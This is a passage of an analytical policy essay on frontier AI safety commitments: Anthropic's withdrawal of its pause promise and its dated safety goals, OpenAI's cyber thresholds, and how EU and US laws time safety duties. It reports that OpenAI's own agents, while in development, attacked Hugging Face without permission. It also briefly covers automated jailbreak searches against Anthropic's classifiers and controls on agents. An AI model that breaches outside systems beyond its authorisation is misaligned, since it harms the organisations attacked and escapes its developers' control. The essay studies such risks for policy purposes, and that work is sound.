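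The pressure arises because a halt is much more disruptive than filters, and so takes a much higher probability of danger to justify. If a company thinks an unnecessary halt lasting years is three times as bad as missing a dangerous model, it should halt only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 75%. If declaring a threshold crossed automatically triggers a halt, the company will want 75% confidence before declaring it. A model with a 50% chance of being dangerous would then officially be below the threshold. Separating the risk assessment from the decision to halt, as version 3.0 does, gives the company less reason to shade the assessment, but no longer guarantees that a frank assessment will have any effect.

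Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company pausing alone would achieve little. Suppose the leader stops for $P$ months and its closest competitor is $L$ months behind and doesn't slow down. The arrival of the dangerous capability is then delayed by at most

$$\min(P, L)$$

months. With a three-year pause and a three-month lead, the world gains three months, and for the remaining 33 the more cautious company is no longer at the frontier. Karnofsky expects some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity, and thinks that in today's politics the company would look deluded, because it couldn't prove that its models were dangerous. He adds that a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is leading the race. He does think that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust himself to specify them in advance.

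This calculation leaves out any effect on the competitor. If the competitor or a government followed the leader's example and slowed down, the gain could be much larger than three months. If the competitor raised more money and hired the leader's researchers, the gain could be smaller. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. Still, the calculation gives fair reason to doubt that a company's promise to pause would, by itself, hold back the whole industry for as long as the safeguards took to build.

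A problem with the argument about achievable targets is that safeguards become unachievable when capability arrives sooner than expected or work on them starts too late. A company that drops requirements it can no longer meet in time therefore drops them in exactly the situation the capability threshold was meant to handle. Some of the difficulty was avoidable. High security takes several years to put in place, and a trigger for starting work, set in 2023, might have made the 2026 target less daunting, although Anthropic could still have missed it.

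### What the change did to trust

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought that dropping the promise cost less than it appeared to. They see three courses that the company could have taken once it could no longer meet its own requirements:

- It could have paused and fallen behind.
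- It could have kept the promise and then used the exception for competitors, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk.
- It could have dropped the promise openly, explained why, and published more about its risks.

They prefer the last, although they still expect it to make companies more likely to release unacceptably risky models. A promise to pause at least means that a company would do more damage to its reputation by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A report in which the company admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

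Critics, including Mowshowitz, accused Anthropic of breaking trust. The policy had included the exception for competitors since 2024, but in a footnote, and many people had understood the promise to be firm. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for it. But he objects to treating the policy as sacred, because people who expect punishment for every revision will be afraid to admit mistakes.

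Both points have some merit, but they concern different audiences. Employees can judge whether a revision improves the company's safety work. Outsiders who supported Anthropic, or opposed stricter laws, because of its promise to pause relied on a commitment the company has since withdrawn. They have good reason to discount its next promise even if the revision was sensible. Other developers may also copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports and published goals that came with them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have reduced the damage with inexpensive new commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

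### Anthropic's dated goals

Without the threat of a pause, Anthropic needed another way to get safety work done, so it set dated goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) says it may change the goals but will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to motivate people to meet the goals. He compares a good goal to a runner's personal best, because he thinks most runners run faster when they aim to beat their own record than when they aim for the world record.

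The table combines the roadmap, as it stood in late November 2026, with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as done on 8 July |
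| First phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that beats outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
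| Proposal on embedding outside evaluators in companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Proposal on controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvement in security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

This is a respectable record, though the first two goals were easy. Writing a report and choosing some projects are useful steps, but neither protects a model. The jailbreak search was a more serious test. Anthropic ran its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, against three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, whereas the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic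 judged the result itself and has not yet published the details. If the result holds up, AI shortened the lead time for safety work here, since the company had been only moderately confident of finishing by January.

Anthropic's extreme-security prototype shows how a dated goal can slip without being technically missed. In May, ten days before the deadline, the company postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements, which was a defensible choice. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much working on such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running models on isolated systems soon. The original goal also included matching physical security, but Anthropic largely left this out and still counted the goal as broadly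 achieved.

Anthropic retired the goal about Claude's constitution, its published description of how Claude should behave, even though some of the work was incomplete. It had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also tried a separate check for training data that conflicted with the constitution, but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A clean result in 2026 is weak evidence about 2027, because Anthropic's training keeps changing and its models do more and more of the work. Stopping the routine check would be sensible if the process were stable.

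The dates also have to be early enough for the capability they prepare for. Anthropic wrote that AI might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security improvement isn't due until July 2027. If the threshold is reached in January and models' time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the time horizon will grow by a factor of about 2.8 before the security work is finished. Even then, Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the items on its list. The company said in its November filing that it might imminently meet its research threshold, which was a good reason to bring the July date forward, but the roadmap still had the same date later that month.

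Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic sets the goals and decides whether it has met them, and Williams and Freund describe the company as "grading its own homework". It also redacts the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, which is a real check if they are willing to complain.

### Did these policies distract from regulation?

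The advocate of slowing down who debated Karnofsky has a more general complaint about if-then commitments, which is that people who might have pressed governments directly to restrict AI development spent 2024 and 2025 on evaluations and company policies instead. The advocate argues that nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to a government's decisions, so this work gave legislators little they could use. The advocate thinks it would have been better to explain the danger to policymakers directly, because in the advocate's experience those who engage with it seriously want to prevent superintelligence and then find their own ways to do so.

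Karnofsky replied that attempts to slow AI down had not made much progress either. He said that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed what companies do, and he saw parts of this practice in Californian and European rules. He also thought it unfair to compare one narrow programme, getting companies to adopt these policies, with every possible kind of direct regulation. He argued that a narrow proposal to pause AI should be compared with the narrow proposal for company policies, and general advocacy of regulation with general advocacy of testing and transparency. He thought testing had achieved more on both comparisons.

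Karnofsky and the advocate also disagreed about how much effort went into these policies. The advocate first claimed that most of Anthropic's safety work was organised around its policy, but lowered the estimate to 15% to 20% of the company's work after Karnofsky objected. If almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic, as the advocate believes, that is under a tenth of the field's effort, not counting work by other companies and evaluators. This is substantial, but too little to explain by itself why governments haven't restricted AI development. Karnofsky's evidence also has a weakness, because governments found it easy to adopt practices that companies had already accepted. Companies had accepted those practices partly because they did little to slow development.

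Another critic proposes *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which companies would act as if bound by what a careful person would have written in, say, 2020. Such a commitment might have required AI developers to pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. The critic argues that models have now met, or nearly met, the conditions people would have set, so companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on suitable safeguards and companies have put them in place. In the critic's view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if a few of the results are debatable.

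This proposal addresses a real problem, since people get used to each new capability and move the line. But someone writing an imaginary commitment today knows which conditions models have met and can choose the ones that give the desired answer. People in 2020 could also have been wrong about what was dangerous. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 protections for a model that could do half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that this level of ability did not warrant those protections and had made it a checkpoint for further testing instead.

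Companies' actual past policies are therefore a better basis for the exercise than imagined ones. Applied to 2025, Anthropic's first policy would have required it to write the ASL-4 protections before training a model that triggered its ASL-3 tests. A second comparison involves the threshold for entry-level research, which Anthropic removed on 24 February 2026, two weeks after acknowledging that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. Doing so would have required a documented case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The company did much of that work anyway in its published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Companies could make such comparisons routine by publishing, with each revision, what the previous version would have required for their current models. They would still be free to correct mistakes, but readers could see when a correction also removed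 an obligation.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks were tested within a single year. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and the promise to halt applies.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a new model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-3. The company applied safeguards before it was certain that the model needed them, which is how the framework was supposed to work. Then in July the company's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Safeguards on a released product do not prevent an attack that starts inside the developer's own systems. Preventing one depends on controls on agents in development, and the framework's clearest requirement for those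 controls applies only at Critical.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It tightened its controls and paused the parts of its work on the model that did not meet them. If OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold, as it did for High in February, its framework would have required a complete halt until it had specified safeguards for Critical. The tightened controls may have been those safeguards, but outsiders had little way to tell. OpenAI's response is consistent with the calculation about filters and halts, which predicts that a company will apply a precaution in full when the burden is small but only in part when it would stop development.

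In September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and released it with restricted cyber features. By the company's account, the safeguards for the public were ready in time. The threshold affected which features customers got and may have delayed the release a little, but it didn't prevent it. Inside the company, however, agents capable of a real attack were running before the controls that could have contained them were in place, and OpenAI tightened those controls after the attack.

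The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. This was a stronger restriction than any the company had placed on the earlier Astra, but a new cyber threshold cannot have caused it, because Critical is the framework's highest level. Once a model reaches that level, its successors have no higher threshold to cross, however much more capable they are. OpenAI would need either higher levels or a rule based on each new model's behaviour and the strength of its controls.

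### Triggers as a spur and as a brake

A threshold can spur a company to build safeguards, and it can stop the company from going further without them. The evidence for the first effect comes mainly from ASL-3, and it doesn't show which part of the policy was responsible. Staff may have hurried because Anthropic had threatened to stop training, or because the leadership had announced a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. Karnofsky thinks it was mostly the announcement. The roadmap will help to test this, because it keeps the public goals and removes the threat. The goals due in January and July 2027 should be the most informative, since they require many departments to change how they work, as ASL-3 did. If Anthropic meets them, the threat was probably less important than its defenders believe, but if it keeps moving the dates, the threat may have mattered more than Karnofsky thought.

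There is less evidence that a threshold can stop a company. Anthropic's changelog records no pause in training caused by a threshold, and the company withdrew its general promise before reaching the levels at which a pause would have been most expensive. OpenAI did stop some work, but only after an attack showed what its agents could do. Waiting for an incident is a poor substitute for a threshold, because by then someone has already been harmed, and the next incident might be irreversible.

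Two companies are a small sample, and a threshold might work better for a developer with a large lead or a less expensive safeguard. But both companies faced the same difficulty: a developer that stops on its own is the only one to lose ground, while its competitors share the benefit. If every developer were required to stop, stopping would no longer mean falling behind. Anthropic now says policymakers may need to target the pace of AI development directly, since automated research could outpace safety measures. It has set a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a proposal for doing so or explain why it decided against one.

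## Putting dates and capability triggers into law

A law could make every developer stop at the same point, but so far legislators have required less. Most laws on advanced AI require developers to publish safety plans, test their models and report serious incidents. These requirements apply from a set date and above a compute threshold, which serves as a proxy for capability.

| Law | Who must comply | From when | Main duties |
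|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations | 2 August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
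| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), treats the three state laws as sharing common requirements. Khan is less optimistic in her commentary on it for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She points out that the state laws, the European rules and companies' voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so a developer can't assume that a report written for one government will satisfy another.

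Europe's rules applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers had that year to work out with the Commission's AI Office what compliance meant.

A compute threshold also works partly as a date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, leading models would reach California's threshold, which is ten times Europe's, about 20 months after reaching Europe's. If developers start spending faster, both thresholds apply sooner without anyone amending the law.

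In the AI Act, the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The experts who drafted the European code of practice on safety stressed, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that this risk is specific to capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. They wrote the code assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. So the underlying European test is how capable a model is relative to others. That test always covers the leading models, but it doesn't measure whether they have become dangerous.

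The thresholds for dangerous capabilities are in the developers' own documents. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with that framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, is therefore enforceable only until the company removes it from the framework.

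### The defence of compute thresholds

Compute is a rough measure of capability, but Heim and Koessler argue that it is the best available way to decide which models need further scrutiny. It is easy to measure early and easy to check. It also rises with cost, so a compute threshold doesn't burden small companies. A developer can evade the threshold by training with less compute, but this usually produces a weaker model.

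They too want compute to be only a first filter, but they would let a law impose precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer could remove them if they proved unnecessary. Anthropic treated its ASL-3 protections this way, except that the company decided for itself when to apply them.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds from the point of view of small companies. Without one, a regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would have to test every new model for them. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a full set of tests costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $500 million, while testing the 20 largest would cost $10 million. Other filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, which is too late for a model that helps people make weapons.

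The argument works well as long as the dangerous models are among the 20 largest. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much computation. They still wanted to count only the main run, partly because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total. Developers have since put far more computation into those stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This change favors the approach in the AI Act's recitals, which suggest counting all training before release.

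Transformer also proposes covering any model that matches the capabilities of models above the compute threshold, whatever its size. It admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". But the rule would close the most serious gap. A regulator could apply it using cheap general tests, because the results would only determine which models need a thorough examination.

Legislators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above it are harmless, and cheaper computation brings more small developers into scope every year. A threshold that rose automatically would keep the law focused on a few companies, but it might exempt models that were still dangerous.

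### A duty to forecast

Europe has also linked capability stages to dates. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one optional way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers and describe the safeguards needed at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

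The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state the developer's assumptions and uncertainties. Developers may use surveys or forecasts that they produce together. They must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. This avoids part of the secrecy problem in METR's review of Anthropic, because an official can see a company's forecast without competitors seeing it.

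METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes an illustrative tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company must have security at RAND's Level 3 before developing such a model. METR warns that the measures in its example may not be sufficient, but it is easy to forecast when a model will reach a tier written this way. A company whose best model manages two-hour challenges is two doublings away. That is about 8 months if the length of the challenges its models can manage doubles every four months, and 14 months if it doubles every seven.

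The AI Office also needs to know the lead time for safeguards, which the forecasting clause doesn't require developers to report. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer reports a 10% chance of exceeding its current tier by July 2027 and a 50% chance by July 2028. If the next tier's security takes 18 months to build and the developer starts immediately, it will be ready in July 2028, with a 50% chance of being late. To keep that chance to 10%, the developer would have had to start in January 2026. An official who didn't know about the 18 months could find both the forecast and the list of safeguards satisfactory. Adding the lead time to the required estimates would take developers little extra work.

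A developer also has some reason to forecast late dates, since an early one invites questions about why the safeguards aren't ready. The AI Office can counter this by keeping the forecasts and comparing them with what happens. It would soon know which companies' models regularly reached thresholds before the forecast dates.

The Code's timetable for reviews also uses both kinds of timing. A developer must reassess its framework 12 months after releasing a model, and every 12 months after that, or when it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, "whichever is sooner". Reasons include a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so the early reviews matter much more than the annual one. The annual deadline is mainly useful when a developer misses or ignores a change that should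 have prompted an earlier review.

### How Europe replaced a condition with a date

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, which it mostly identifies by their use, such as selecting job applicants, assessing students or helping to run a power grid. Companies were due to comply with most of these rules from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards they needed for this were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance.

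In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" existed, the rules would apply six months later to stand-alone systems and twelve months later to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. If the decision came late or never, the rules would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

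TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen denied the Commission was backing down and said the purpose was to have standards and guidelines in place before the rules applied. Supporters of the clause expected it to give companies legal certainty, since no company would have to follow a rule before it knew how to comply. But companies also want to know when a rule begins, and William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, noted that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide. It advised companies to keep preparing.

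According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the condition. They replaced it with fixed dates, using the Commission's long-stop dates. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that delays in producing standards and setting up national bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

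The Commission's version could have brought the rules into force sooner than the final law does, but never later. If the Commission had found the standards adequate on 1 January 2027, for example, companies with stand-alone systems would have had to comply by July, five months before the fixed date. Legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start so that everyone could plan around fixed dates. They also kept some of the risk that the condition was meant to remove, because the standards could still be missing in December 2027.

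When legislators negotiated over a trigger with a long-stop date, they could agree on the date more easily than on who should decide whether the condition had been met, so they kept only the date. Because the condition never took effect, nobody can compare its results with those of the date alone.

The condition also differed from a capability trigger, which brings a duty forward when AI progresses faster than expected. A condition about standards postpones the duty when committees and officials are slow, whatever AI can do by then. The Commission would also have judged the adequacy of guidance that it was partly responsible for producing. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed.

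Opinions of the delay differ, even among people who dislike the original rules. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* cites Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer who thought the delay was inevitable because companies could not practically have met the August 2026 date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU merely bought itself time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems largely unchanged. Her criticism applies to any postponement, because a new date helps only if someone uses the extra months to fix what made the old one hard to meet.

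The EU postponed the stand-alone rules by 16 months, to December 2027. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold over those 16 months. That may not matter much for a rule about sorting job applications, because the harm doesn't depend on the most capable models, but it would matter a great deal for a rule about weight security. Companies may also have learned from the postponement that European deadlines can change, in which case some will wait to see whether the rules are postponed again.

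### The call for capability-based law

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", a different kind of federal law (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wanted the duties to apply to the few laboratories with the most capable models and to be proportionate to capability and risk. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, and said a developer that could not meet the agreed standard without slowing down should put safety first.

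The main argument for such a law, as for any capability-stage criterion, is that nobody has to guess the date. It would also require nothing of a small developer far from the frontier. OpenAI's own behaviour illustrates the idea of acting when capabilities advance. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led the company to support some Californian bills that it had not previously endorsed.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to prefer a federal law. In the June blueprint, OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would undergo regular outside assessments, but the blueprint doesn't specify the thresholds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would examine the most capable ones before release, once it had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards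 but not block a release. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Khan mainly objects that the law would depend on measurements that don't exist. There is no agreed test for AI that improves itself or escapes human control, and methods for testing cyber and biological risks are also unsettled. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the tests with the companies, using measurements the companies supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the test decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could become a set of rules written by the industry. Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had not decided which incidents companies must report.

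Under a capability law, a company may also learn only after training that its model has crossed the threshold. If the law then requires security that takes three years to build, the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that it can't lawfully keep on its servers. Changing the tests as AI improves makes planning harder still. Khan notes that American agencies must consult the public and give reasons when they rewrite binding rules. That procedure makes rules predictable and harder for companies to capture, but it takes time that a regulator may not have.

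The blueprint also does little to connect a capability test to a government's decisions, which is the gap the advocate of slowing down complained about. After a bad result, the government would publish a recommendation, but the developer could still release the model. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a stronger system in June, with testing like that for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a release. This would connect the test to the decision, but it would still depend on having a capability test.

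Europe now has one rule in which a model's capabilities trigger a duty. The 2026 law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system from which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. This second part has the form of an if-then commitment. It starts to apply on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

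This shows that such a rule is legally possible. It works because the harmful capability is visible in the output and the harm was already happening when legislators acted. An inspector can often tell in an afternoon whether a system produces these images, while the wet-lab trial of novices took eight weeks and was still inconclusive. Legislators can therefore use capability triggers where there are quick, clear tests, such as tests of whether a system can break into a standard set of computers, and use triggers based on compute or dates for dangers that testers can't yet measure.

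OpenAI also supports a duty based on what a model has done. After the attack on Hugging Face, Lehane wanted developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had circumvented without permission, including during testing. Such an event is easier to prove than a capability. A rule triggered by one would come too late to prevent the first attack, but it could impose stricter controls before the next.

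### What applies while the condition is unmet

Khan says the blueprint's release rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI had two teams that each took six weeks per model, it could examine about 17 models a year. If five laboratories each released six important models a year, 13 of the 30 would reach the public without a finished examination. Faster progress would mean more releases, and a larger share of them would be unexamined. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it is late, or increasing its funding as the number of models grows.

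The blueprint would make examinations mandatory only once CAISI has enough capacity. Europe rejected a similar condition, but that one included a long-stop date, when the duty would start regardless. The blueprint has no such date, so mandatory examinations may never begin if Congress underfunds CAISI. A legislature that delays a duty until an agency is ready should set a long-stop date and say what developers must do if the agency still can't perform the tests by then.

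A readiness condition is much safer if a strict rule applies until the condition is met. Khan worries that Congress will cancel state laws immediately, leaving a gap of several years before the federal tests work. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has examined, say, ten models. Developers would then remain under the state laws during any delay, and companies that wanted a single national standard would have a reason to help CAISI get started.

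### Drafting options

Legislators have five main ways to write the timing of a safety duty, and can combine them.

| Option | Strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone can plan for it, and no test is needed | The capability arrives first, or legislators postpone the date |
| Capability trigger | The duty follows the danger | Testers disagree, or confirm the capability too late |
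| Trigger with a long-stop date | The duty applies even if nobody notices the trigger | Developers plan for the later date, or legislators keep only the date |
| Dated duty to define the trigger | The law can pass before the tests exist | The agency misses its deadline |
| Scheduled review | Regulators can correct a bad forecast | The review is too slow, or weakens the rule |

A fixed date works best for a duty that is useful at any level of capability and easy to check, such as publishing a framework or setting up a testing body. For a safeguard that takes years to build, the long-stop date should apply to the start of the work, as in the earlier comparison of four rules. If the date applies to finishing, those responsible may not plan for it until too little time is left.

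If a law sets a deadline for an agency to define the capability trigger, it also needs a default definition that applies if the agency is late. Without one, the delay hurts the people waiting for the definition, as with the European guidelines. The default should be workable but strict, so that developers have a reason to help the agency finish.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which developers SB 53 covers. The legislature still has to pass any change, which could take another year. An agency can act faster if the law lets it tighten a threshold itself. But if the agency could loosen the threshold just as freely, it would face the pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic, so the law could require a legislative vote for postponements.

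The regulator's requirement for weight security could use all five options. Conditions (a) and (b) are the ones in the rewritten threshold, half of a laboratory's research tasks by working time or one and a half times its earlier pace:

> 1. A developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must begin preparing the required security within three months of this law taking effect.
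> 2. The security must be working before the developer meets condition (a) or (b), and in any case by 1 July 2030. A developer that meets either condition without working security may not train more capable models until the security is working.
> 3. The regulator must publish the tests for both conditions by 1 July 2027. Until it does, the examiner uses the test that would show the condition met soonest, chosen from those published before this law passed.
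> 4. The regulator reviews the tests and dates every six months. It may make them stricter, but only the legislature may relax them.

The 2030 date is based on the law taking effect in early 2027 and the security taking about three years to put in place. The compute threshold only determines who must start preparing, so a mistake in setting it wastes some money but doesn't halt anyone's research.

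The second clause would be the hardest to pass. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic had probably met condition (b) by October 2026, so the law would bar it from training more capable models from the day it took effect, possibly for three years. Competitors that had not yet met either condition could continue until they did. A law that covered only American companies would also give foreign developers time to catch up. Legislators could soften the clause by allowing training to continue under interim security, such as RAND's Level 3 with strict limits on who can access the weights. They would then have to accept that, for up to three years, a determined state could probably steal the models.
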